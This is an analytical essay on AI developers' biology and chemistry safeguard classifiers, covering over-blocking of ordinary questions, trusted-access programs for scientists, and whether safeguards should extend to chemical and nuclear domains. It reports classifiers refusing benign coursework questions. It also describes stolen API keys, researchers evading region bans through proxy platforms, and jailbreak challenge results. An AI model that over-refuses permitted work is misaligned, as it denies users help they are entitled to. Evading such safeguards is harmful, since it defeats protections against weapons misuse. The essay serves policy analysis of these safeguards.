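The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how the body restores its energy stores after hard exercise. They also included a chemistry question about what infrared spectroscopy, a standard laboratory technique, can reveal about a molecule.

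The overall rate of 36% applies only to this test, because the tester deliberately chose five of the eight subjects from in or near the areas where the classifiers would probably act. The rates for individual subjects are also imprecise, because each subject had only 15 questions. A classifier that blocked 82% of high-school biology questions overall would still block all 15 about one time in 20.

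The write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. That difference could easily be chance. If the classifier were equally likely to block questions in both subjects, the four questions that got through would all come from virology about 5% of the time. The evidence is much stronger that Fable 5 blocked most elementary biology at the time of the test.

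Opus 4.8 answered every question, including the virology questions, even though Anthropic's recent frontier models all have the older ASL-3 classifiers. The blocks on Fable 5 therefore almost certainly came from the new, broader classifiers.

Each blocked question in this test ended in an error message about Anthropic's usage policy, and the tester did not see Opus answer in place of Fable 5. The tester warned that in a program that runs several AI agents together, one such error could stop the whole job, even if only a small part of it involved biology. Stopping the job would be worse than returning a slightly weaker answer, and neither the number of blocked questions nor Anthropic's count of flagged sessions accounts for this.

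### The August revision

Anthropic changed the biology classifier in its own products on August 6, 2026, and described the change in a post the next day. Versions on other companies' cloud services were to follow. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail. It had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training examples from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

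In its own testing, Anthropic found that these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It expected the most improvement on everyday questions, such as ones about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and said clinicians would also get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

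An 85% reduction may therefore make no difference to the people who most need the model's ability in biology. The table extends the earlier example, again with invented numbers. Of 100,000 requests, 1,000 concern biology, and 150 of those come from professional researchers in the restricted fields.

| Requests | Number | Blocked at launch | Blocked after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and coursework | 850 | 850 | 0 |
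| Restricted research fields | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| All other subjects | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 150 (0.15%) |

In this example, the total number of blocks falls by exactly 85% while the researchers' rate stays at 100%. The real pattern is surely less clear-cut, because some everyday questions still trigger a switch and some research questions get through. Anthropic has not published separate rates for students, clinicians and researchers, or for chemistry, so outsiders cannot tell how close the example is to the real pattern.

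Press reaction was cautiously positive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, wrote that over-blocking had become a running joke, and quoted an observer who joked that the revised model still would not explain how babies are made. She also wrote that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task.

### Mistakes and deliberate restrictions

In its explanation of the revision, Anthropic sorts biology questions into four groups. The classifier deliberately blocks clearly harmful questions and dual-use ones, and it should let clearly benign ones through. It also blocks questions that are very likely benign, as a precaution, and Anthropic calls this fourth group a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, which followed a temporary suspension of the model in the summer, describes the same practice in cybersecurity.

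At launch the margin included almost all ordinary biology. Anthropic calls blocks in the margin false positives, although it chose to accept them. Blocking the giraffe question was what the classifier was designed to do if its intended scope was nearly all of biology, but an error if the scope was only dangerous and dual-use biology. The 120-question test doesn't show which scope was intended, and it doesn't need to, because the student gets no answer either way.

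The distinction matters more for deciding what to fix. A switch triggered by "hello!" is a malfunction, and Anthropic should correct it whatever its policy on biology. Blocks in the margin should become rarer as the classifier recognizes more harmless questions, and the August revision seems to have achieved much of that. Better classification will not help a toxicologist whose work is within the dual-use scope. She will gain access only if Anthropic changes that scope or exempts her as a vetted scientist.

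Anthropic defends the remaining restriction with examples of medical research that closely resembles dangerous work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker could present a dangerous project as work of this kind. The examples support caution about dual-use questions, but they also show that the restriction covers valuable medical research. Anthropic has published no estimate of how much research its users lose, so nobody can compare that loss directly with the reduction in risk.

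### Whether the new classifier misses more

A developer can reduce false positives by making a classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it instead taught the classifier to distinguish benign questions from dual-use ones more accurately, which can reduce both kinds of mistake. The 85% figure alone isn't enough to confirm this. Anthropic would also have to report how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed.

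The company "verified the new classifier would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a miss rate or say how the new classifier's performance compared with the previous one's. Suppose the launch classifier caught 995 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the revised one caught 985. Both would generally trigger, but misses would have tripled, from 5 to 15.

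Anthropic had published more in other cases. In 2025 it reported how many attacks the biology classifiers on Claude Opus 4 had stopped. At Fable 5's launch, it published several results for the cybersecurity safeguards, including that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many tasks. Anthropic could keep its harmful biology prompts secret and still report the share that each version of the classifier caught, with and without jailbreaks.

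Other protections limit the danger if the revised classifier misses more. The older ASL-3 classifiers were part of Fable 5's safeguards at launch and presumably still cover the core of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic to models of this class, which it uses to look for attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. These measures are reasons to think the revision was safe, but they do not replace measuring the revised classifier.

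### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic was probably restating the result of its August update to the biology classifier, since the help page covers both models and mentions only that update. If the biology figure instead describes a second 85% reduction, only about 2% of the original fallbacks would remain.

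The safeguards also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. When biologists leave for another model, the measured fallback rate can fall even if the classifier has not improved. Running a fixed set of test questions after each update would avoid this problem.

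Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the public version still has additional safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. By the autumn, Anthropic said the biology safeguards covered "a large fraction" of dual-use queries, and it listed drug design alongside virology, toxicology and molecular design. It still sent flagged biology, chemistry and life-science requests to Opus 5, which has its own safeguards, and advised against using either Fable model for professional biology research.

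## Exemptions for vetted scientists

A developer can keep a broad block for the public and lift part of it for scientists it has vetted. Claude Fable 5 diverts many requests from virologists, toxicologists and drug designers, who without an exemption would have to wait for Anthropic to narrow the block. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this kind of trusted access, mainly for biology and mainly to people at established organizations.

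### The ASL-3 exemptions of 2025

Anthropic introduced its first exemptions with the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to avoid "blanket restrictions that might hinder legitimate use". It checked each organization's legitimacy, security and past compliance, and also required an established relationship with it. Even a laboratory doing respectable work would have had neither such a relationship nor a record of compliance if it had never been a customer.

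Each exemption had a defined scope, and Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on if it found misuse or requests outside that scope. If an exemption covers only part of what a classifier blocks, but Anthropic can only turn off the whole classifier, it has to rely on refusal training and later monitoring to enforce the exemption's limits.

Anthropic did not report how many organizations received an exemption. In a later risk report, it still listed access controls among its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

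### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Vetted organizations can use the Mythos version of Anthropic's strongest models instead of the more restricted Fable version. Life sciences researchers apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a separate Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The cyber program also unlocks advanced abilities on three other current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and on future ones. Anthropic offers life scientists "advanced capabilities" but doesn't list the models. It also doesn't specify on the product page what applicants must prove or which requests stay blocked after approval.

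Some companies will dislike the default 30-day data retention for Mythos models, since a drug developer's prompts may contain unpublished molecules. Anthropic plans a system that runs automated misuse checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible cyber customers who already have zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not keep their conversations, can continue with it. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

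Anthropic's test results roughly indicate what scientists gain from approval. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, presumably because the safeguards did not intervene in most tasks.

The comparison is less direct for protein design, which is closer to the restricted work. On a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2. A scientist without approval might lose little by using Opus 5.5 for this task, if its safeguards let the request through. These are single scores from the developer, and a small difference on a test could matter more over months of research.

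### OpenAI's programs for biology

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. An institution requests an application through its account representative, and OpenAI reviews the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use. After approval, OpenAI's models may give more detailed answers in dual-use areas. They still block content associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

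Organizations can also apply through a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, even if they have no existing agreement. This program covers OpenAI's mainline models. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organization. The research must have a biological purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may approve uses such as vaccine development, genomics, clinical work, regulatory compliance and supervised scientific education.

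Under the terms, customers must do much of the work of preventing misuse. OpenAI asks organizations to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms and a third party claims damages.

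Organizations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for biological reasoning. GPT-Rosalind's early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Research & Development World.

In describing these programs, neither company gives the number of applicants, the share it approves or the usual waiting time. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much over-blocking the exemptions undo. If a classifier blocked every request from 1,000 research groups, exempting 50 of them would leave 95% blocked, while exempting 800 would leave 20% blocked. Waiting time matters too, because an exemption that takes six months may arrive after a student's project has ended.

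### Chemists, nuclear engineers and radiation specialists

The verification programs that Anthropic names for Mythos 5.2 cover life sciences and cybersecurity. OpenAI's program requires a biological purpose. Neither company describes an equivalent program for chemistry, nuclear technology or work with radiation.

Some people in those fields could still qualify as biologists. A chemist who designs drugs is developing therapies, and a toxicologist who studies pesticide poisoning may be doing biomedical or public-health research. But an engineer planning for a phosgene leak at a plastics factory has no biological purpose to declare, and neither does a reactor physicist. A hospital physicist is a borderline case because OpenAI accepts clinical work, but a question about replacing a radioactive source in a treatment machine isn't really biology research.

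The older ASL-3 exemptions were less tied to one field. Anthropic offered them for "dual-use science and technology applications", so a chemical manufacturer that was already a customer might have obtained one. Anthropic gave no example of an exemption outside biology.

Nuclear engineers do not need an exemption from Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because it monitors conversations without blocking answers. Fable 5's classifiers, however, divert chemistry requests as well as biology requests, so an industrial chemist may already face a restriction that the life-science program was not designed to lift.

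If a developer widened its blocking classifiers to all four domains, many more people, including reactor engineers, industrial radiographers and arms-control inspectors, would, like the chemist, lose answers and have no exemption program to apply to. The developer could avoid this by opening a program to them before widening the block. For radiation work, it might accept the licenses that hospitals and companies already need in order to keep strong radioactive sources. Reactor physics would be harder, because reviewers might need classified knowledge to recognize a suspicious request.

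### Students, small firms and poorer countries

Even in biology, these programs suit large institutions best. OpenAI allows supervised scientific education, so a university could seek access for a course or a laboratory group. A student could apply only with authority to act for the university. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them.

A small company with a legitimate project may still struggle to meet the conditions. OpenAI's examples of controls against insider misuse include dividing sensitive duties between people, which is difficult for a firm with two employees. The promise to cover OpenAI's costs is also a greater risk for a start-up than for Moderna. GPT-Rosalind's early users are all well-established organizations, although this does not show that OpenAI turned smaller ones away.

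Scientists in poorer countries face some of the same obstacles and may also have trouble paying. Mythos 5.2 costs at least $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a group that sent it 10 million tokens in a month and received one million back would pay at least $120. That is little to a large drug company but could be a real expense for a laboratory with a small software budget.

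*Expanding our support for scientists* (Anthropic, 2026) announced 10,000 subscriptions for scientists around the world, free or at $15 a month for one year. Anthropic's AI for Science program gives successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits, but it is designed for researchers affiliated with research institutions. Both offers make Claude cheaper, but a virologist whose requests the classifiers divert would still need verification to get past them.

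Location can exclude a scientist, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic does not serve some countries, and government controls can narrow access further. After an interruption to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations with the US government's approval, according to its notice "Claude Mythos 5 export controls have been lifted". A foreign laboratory could not have qualified by showing that it had excellent biosafety.

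Dropping the institutional checks would help these users but remove much of the protection. A small laboratory might instead apply through a university that has a biosafety committee and staff who can investigate misuse. The university would then take on some of the responsibility, which it might refuse to do for people it does not employ.

### Misused and stolen accounts

The main security objection is that an exempt account is valuable to an attacker. Someone who steals it, or who already works for the approved organization, can ask questions that the classifiers would normally block.

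Account theft is a practical problem for AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic does not describe the key as exempt from biology safeguards, but three weeks with an exempt key would have been plenty of time to get detailed scientific help.

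The same criminals show the limits of checking someone's past conduct. One of them claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. An attacker can similarly build a good record with an AI developer before misusing an exemption.

Anthropic and OpenAI try to limit the damage by monitoring exempt users and keeping the power to withdraw access. OpenAI's special access program also still blocks weaponization content, so a stolen account does not give access to everything. Its 24-hour reporting rule helps only after the customer suspects something. A thief who copies a key and imitates the laboratory's usual questions could go unnoticed for much longer.

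Monitoring should work better on exempt accounts than on ordinary ones, because there are fewer of them and the developer knows what each is for. If an approved project concerns a vaccine for one virus, questions about an unrelated toxin are easy to spot. A dishonest employee who stays within the approved project is much harder to catch. Neither company has published enough about its exempt users to show how often either happens.

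### What an affiliation can prove

In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It did not describe any of the scientists as approved users. They had evaded its ban on use from certain regions, and Anthropic banned accounts linked to the cases. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

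| Research | Institutional setting | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Apparently civilian researchers, at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A "credible institutional context" | Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
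| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A state-associated disease laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | A state-supported program | Mostly unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A national research program | Mostly unblocked |

These scientists had the kind of affiliation that verification programs look for. The bird-flu researcher worked at a credible institution and spent weeks discussing experimental design and data with Claude. The work could have helped health agencies recognize a dangerous strain early, but it could also have produced a virus capable of starting a pandemic. If a similar researcher in a country Anthropic serves had applied for an exemption, they might have passed the checks on their institution and its mission.

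A military affiliation is not enough to decide whether a scientist should be exempt. It was one reason Anthropic investigated the chikungunya project, but armed forces also develop vaccines to protect their troops. Anthropic acknowledges that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. It was concerned because the project combined a military setting with a plan to make the virus more harmful.

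Applicants may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them the program's overall goal. A scientist in that position could answer every question on an application honestly and still mislead the developer.

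Some of the most useful warning signs appeared only in how people used Claude. The toxin researcher asked it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The orthopoxvirus request came through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers from one account. Vague wording may have an innocent purpose, such as protecting unpublished results, but a developer that checks only an applicant's affiliation would not see it.

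The chikungunya case also shows that a ban does little to stop a determined operator. The researchers used a platform that hid its location and sent its traffic through a service that retained no data. The platform's operator regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026 and redirected biology requests to other models with looser safeguards. An exemption program cannot stop such operators, but it gives honest scientists less reason to use their platforms.

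Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot allow the beneficial uses of this research while blocking the harmful ones, because the requests can be identical. It called trusted-user programs "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The cases support its argument for looking beyond single requests, but they are weaker evidence for trusted access because none tested whether a verification program would have kept out the people it was meant to exclude.

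Outsiders disagreed about how alarming the cases were. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Anthropic's own account does not go that far. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug* reports that the examples "met some skepticism". Readers cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic withheld the necessary details.

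Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Rejecting everyone with such an affiliation would therefore have excluded mostly ordinary researchers. However, the bird-flu project could have been admitted if every credible institution were accepted.

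## Should a threshold in one domain extend safeguards to all four?

Exemptions can undo some of the damage of a broad block, but developers still have to decide how broad the block should be, and so far they have made very different choices.

| Case | Domain with published evidence of danger | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology | Blocked biology |
| OpenAI's filter, 2025 | Biology, though not definitive | Screened biology |
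| Anthropic's nuclear classifier, August 2025 | None | Monitored nuclear topics |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Biology, plus the views of two chemistry experts | Blocked biology and a narrow core of chemistry |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Biology, plus a small chemistry trial | Diverted almost all biology and much of chemistry |

No developer in these cases is known to have blocked all four domains because of evidence about biology. The Fable 5 case comes closest. Anthropic built the nuclear classifier without any published evidence of danger. Developers have evidently set the scope case by case, whatever their policies call the category. There are still serious arguments for covering more than the triggering domain.

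### Whether scientific abilities rise together

Developers train a single model on text from every science, so a model that has become better at virology has probably become better at organic chemistry and reactor physics too. If so, a worrying biology result is also a warning about the other domains, even before anyone tests the model in them. This argument assumes that scores in different sciences rise together, and that a model with a high score in a science can give real help to someone building the related weapons.

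There is good evidence that models' scores in different subjects rise together. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU exam questions in 56 subjects, including biology, chemistry and physics. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between the models' scores was 0.916 and the lowest was 0.489, where 1 means that the scores rise in exact step and 0 means that they are unrelated.

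The choice of models partly explains these high figures. The models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and about 98% were community variants of a few base models. In such a group, large models beat small ones at almost everything, just as ten-year-olds beat six-year-olds at both reading and arithmetic. A developer judging its newest model would compare it with a few others of similar strength, and the correlation among those could be much weaker.

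Other studies found weaker correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses, in which the average correlations were 0.56 and 0.73. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is about 84% at 0.916 but only 31% at 0.56.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single common factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. But the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one overall score predicts most test results well, but models still specialize. Claude models, for example, have often been strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

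None of these studies tested weapons skills, so they don't settle the second premise. Exam scores are an uncertain guide even to ordinary chemistry. Leading models answer most graduate-level science questions correctly, but on *ChemInsight* (2026), a demanding chemistry test, the best of ten models scored 27.8% for the scope of its answers and 10.7% for their depth. Judgments about a model's chemistry ability therefore depend heavily on the test used. Without a matching biology test, these scores cannot show that models are worse at chemistry than at biology.

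The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5, where chemistry experts rated the model's help higher than the median rating in biology. That supports extending safeguards triggered by a biology threshold to at least chemistry. Nobody has published a similar comparison for nuclear or radiological work.

A developer could use one domain as an early warning for others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already does this for automated research. One of its thresholds covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but the company tests only AI research, where it expects models to be strong and finds their ability easier to measure. Biology could serve the same purpose for the other weapons domains. A warning from biology would be a good reason to test chemistry promptly, but it would do little to help the developer decide which chemistry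 questions a classifier should block.

### What an untested domain leaves open

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that the company could not clear got the stricter safeguards. Supporters of wide scope can argue that, by the same standard, those safeguards should also cover any domain that nobody has cleared.

One reply is that Anthropic relied on outside partners to assess the other three domains, though outsiders cannot check results that nobody has published.

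Another reply is that the standard has no natural limit. No developer can prove that its model is harmless in every field, so a rule that blocks every field the developer has not cleared would block most of science. Anthropic made a similar point about its own policy, saying that it did not have to guard against every unlikely path to harm because restrictions with disproportionate downsides could weaken its other work on reducing risk. This reply is sound for far-fetched threats but weaker for nerve agents, which terrorists have already made and used.

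When evidence is missing, it is better to collect some. Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 involved only ten chemists. A trial of that size cannot settle much, but it is quick to run and far more informative than no trial. The gap in chemistry evidence has not closed since then. Even within a joint chemical and biological threshold, the newest automated test for help with novel weapons is about biology. It is a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

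### Toxins and the two weapons conventions

The biological and chemical weapons treaties overlap on toxins such as ricin. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans toxin weapons however the toxin is made. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 puts ricin on its strictest list, along with saxitoxin, a nerve poison that builds up in shellfish. Both treaties would therefore cover saxitoxin that a chemist made without using any organism.

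Because of this overlap, a biology-only safeguard that covers toxins will also act on questions about purification and synthesis that are ordinary chemistry. If it leaves toxins out, an attacker can avoid it by describing a toxin as a molecule and never mentioning the organism it comes from. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report suggests that the problem is real. It described five research cases, and the two in which requests went mostly unblocked concerned venom molecules and redesigned toxins.

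This is a strong argument for planning the chemical and biological safeguards together, but not for adding reactor physics or radioactive sources. It is also limited within chemistry and biology, because toxins do not spread from person to person. They therefore lack the property that led Anthropic to put biology first, and an attack with one would look more like a nerve-agent attack than an epidemic. Some toxins also have large legitimate markets. Doctors and cosmetic clinics, for example, use botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. A developer could close much of the gap by writing rules for the most dangerous toxins, without adding rules for the rest of chemistry.

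### The time it takes to build a safeguard

A developer that waits for proof of danger before it starts building safeguards may have to release a model without the ones it needs, because testing and development can take months. NNSA staff tested Claude for a year before Anthropic and the agency began developing the nuclear classifier. When Anthropic released Fable 5 without a precise biology classifier, it estimated that waiting for one would have taken weeks or months.

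Most of this time goes into deciding what the classifier should catch, since retraining is quick. The NNSA's list of warning signs, for instance, depended on scarce and partly secret expertise.

The delays are a good reason to start work in all four domains early, but a developer can write the rules, train a classifier and run it on real traffic without blocking any requests, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their newest design. If later tests show a danger in that domain, the developer can switch on blocking within days and will already know roughly how many harmless requests the classifier would stop.

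### Materials, equipment and skill

The main argument for deciding domain by domain is that a safeguard on information helps most when information is what the attacker lacks. Anthropic describes the processes it worries about as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", often with one or more bottlenecks. Those bottlenecks differ greatly between the four domains.

| Weapon | What usually stops a small group | What a model could change |
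|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No enriched uranium or plutonium | Very little without the material |
| Radiological | No access to a strong source | Little, since using a source takes little knowledge |
| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, safe production in quantity, dispersal | Choice of method, troubleshooting |
| Biological | Choice of organism, laboratory skill | Choice of method, troubleshooting, design |

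A 1987 accident in Brazil shows how little knowledge a radiological release can require. Two men took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia to sell as scrap, and the capsule was broken open. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, although nobody meant any harm or knew what the material was. Locking the clinic might have prevented the release, which did not depend on any information a chatbot could have refused to give.

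Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, pursued both chemical and biological weapons. It had money, trained scientists and its own production plant. The sarin was impure and the method of release crude, but the attack was still deadly. In 1993 the sect had also sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighborhood, but it used a strain suited to animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The sect got much further in chemistry than in biology, partly because it lacked biological knowledge that a capable model might supply. This supports giving biology priority. But better technical advice could also have made the sarin attack deadlier, which supports some protection in chemistry too.

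These bottlenecks can change. DNA synthesis has become cheaper, and a model could advise on how to obtain equipment. The bottlenecks also apply mainly to small groups. A state with a stock of plutonium has already solved the hardest problem a terrorist would face. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A model's technical help could matter to such states even in a domain where it would be useless to a novice.

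A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons when it can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier", which the company takes to mean specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. Applied to nuclear weapons, the same test would exclude most non-state groups, because their primary barrier is obtaining nuclear material.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

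If skill is a bottleneck in biology, a model that writes good answers may still give a novice little practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

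The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave the participants goals but no protocols, and had them pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

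The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main outcome could easily have been due to chance. The models seem to have helped with growing cells. Participants with models managed this about six days sooner on average, but the difference in success among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied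 the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models lowered the chance of success.

The trial had too few successes to show much about the whole process. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let participants do the tasks separately, which removed several obstacles a real attacker would face.

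Some participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, mistakes that a novice could not easily notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what sterile technique looks like.

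Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had raised scores in Anthropic's planning test to 2.53 times the control group's. The trial and the planning test measured different things, but their results suggest that scores on written plans overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. They do not show that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions, because the trial's results are consistent with an uplift of 1.4 or even 2.6.

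The trial also provides little evidence about current models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Biology has the most evidence of the four domains, but its largest laboratory trial still leaves a wide range of possible effects. Inferring a chemical or nuclear danger from biology results adds further uncertainty, because abilities may not rise together across domains.

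### How much of the risk lies in biology

Anthropic's judgment that biology poses most of the risk is plausible, given how far an epidemic could spread. But risk depends on probability as well as scale, and chemical attacks have happened before, so another is fairly easy to imagine.

Ranking the domains by risk is also not enough to decide which ones the safeguards should cover. Suppose biology accounts for 95% of the total risk and chemistry for 4%. A chemical safeguard is still worth building if the total risk is large and the safeguard has almost no drawbacks, but not if the total is tiny and the safeguard interferes with the work of thousands of chemists. The ranking helps a developer decide what to build first. To decide whether to build the next safeguard at all, the developer has to compare the harm it would prevent with its drawbacks.

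### New false positives and new attackers

Each added domain exposes a new group of legitimate users to the classifiers. The average refusal rate may barely change, but nobody has published the rate that chemists or reactor engineers would face in their everyday work.

More false positives could also weaken protection in biology. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected limited interest in finding jailbreaks because its classifiers affected only a few uses and users with a legitimate need could apply for exceptions. If it blocked much more chemistry, frustrated chemists might look for ways around the classifiers and publish what they found. An attacker could then try the same method on biology.

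Anthropic's public challenge with chemical-weapons questions gives some idea of how likely this is. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. A chemist annoyed by one refusal is unlikely to spend a week's work on a universal jailbreak. But getting one answer is much easier, and if many people share small tricks, a patient attacker could build on them. The challenge used earlier classifiers, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

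A frustrated user can also switch to another company's model, which takes less effort than attacking a classifier. The argument about incentives is plausible but unproven. Anthropic could test it by comparing the number of jailbreak attempts before and after it launched Fable 5 with its broad block. The part about exceptions is weaker for industrial chemists and nuclear engineers, who have no clear way to apply for an exception.

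### A rule for extending a safeguard

These arguments can be combined in a simple comparison. A developer should extend a safeguard to another domain when

*H* > *N* × *f* × *c* + *L*

Here *H* is the expected harm the safeguard prevents in a year, *N* is the number of benign requests in the domain, *f* is the false-positive rate among those requests, *c* is the average cost to the user of each block, and *L* is any loss of protection elsewhere. The developer would add the cost of building and running the classifier to the right-hand side.

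For this purpose *f* has to include every benign request that the safeguard stops, even those that the developer blocks deliberately.

The expected harm can be broken down further into the yearly probability that the model's help would cause an attack, the damage from such an attack, and the share of those attacks that the safeguard would stop. All the numbers in the next table are invented. The values for *L* assume that the existing biology safeguard prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, and that this protection falls by 2.5% when the developer adds chemistry and by 0.5% when it adds nuclear topics.

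| Invented quantity, per year | Chemistry | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests (*N*) | 20 million | 2 million |
| False-positive rate (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Cost per block (*c*) | $5 | $5 |
| Cost to benign users | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Loss of protection elsewhere (*L*) | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$1.5 million** | **$200,000** |
| Probability of an attack caused by the model's help | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 million |
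| Damage from one attack | $2 billion | $500 billion |
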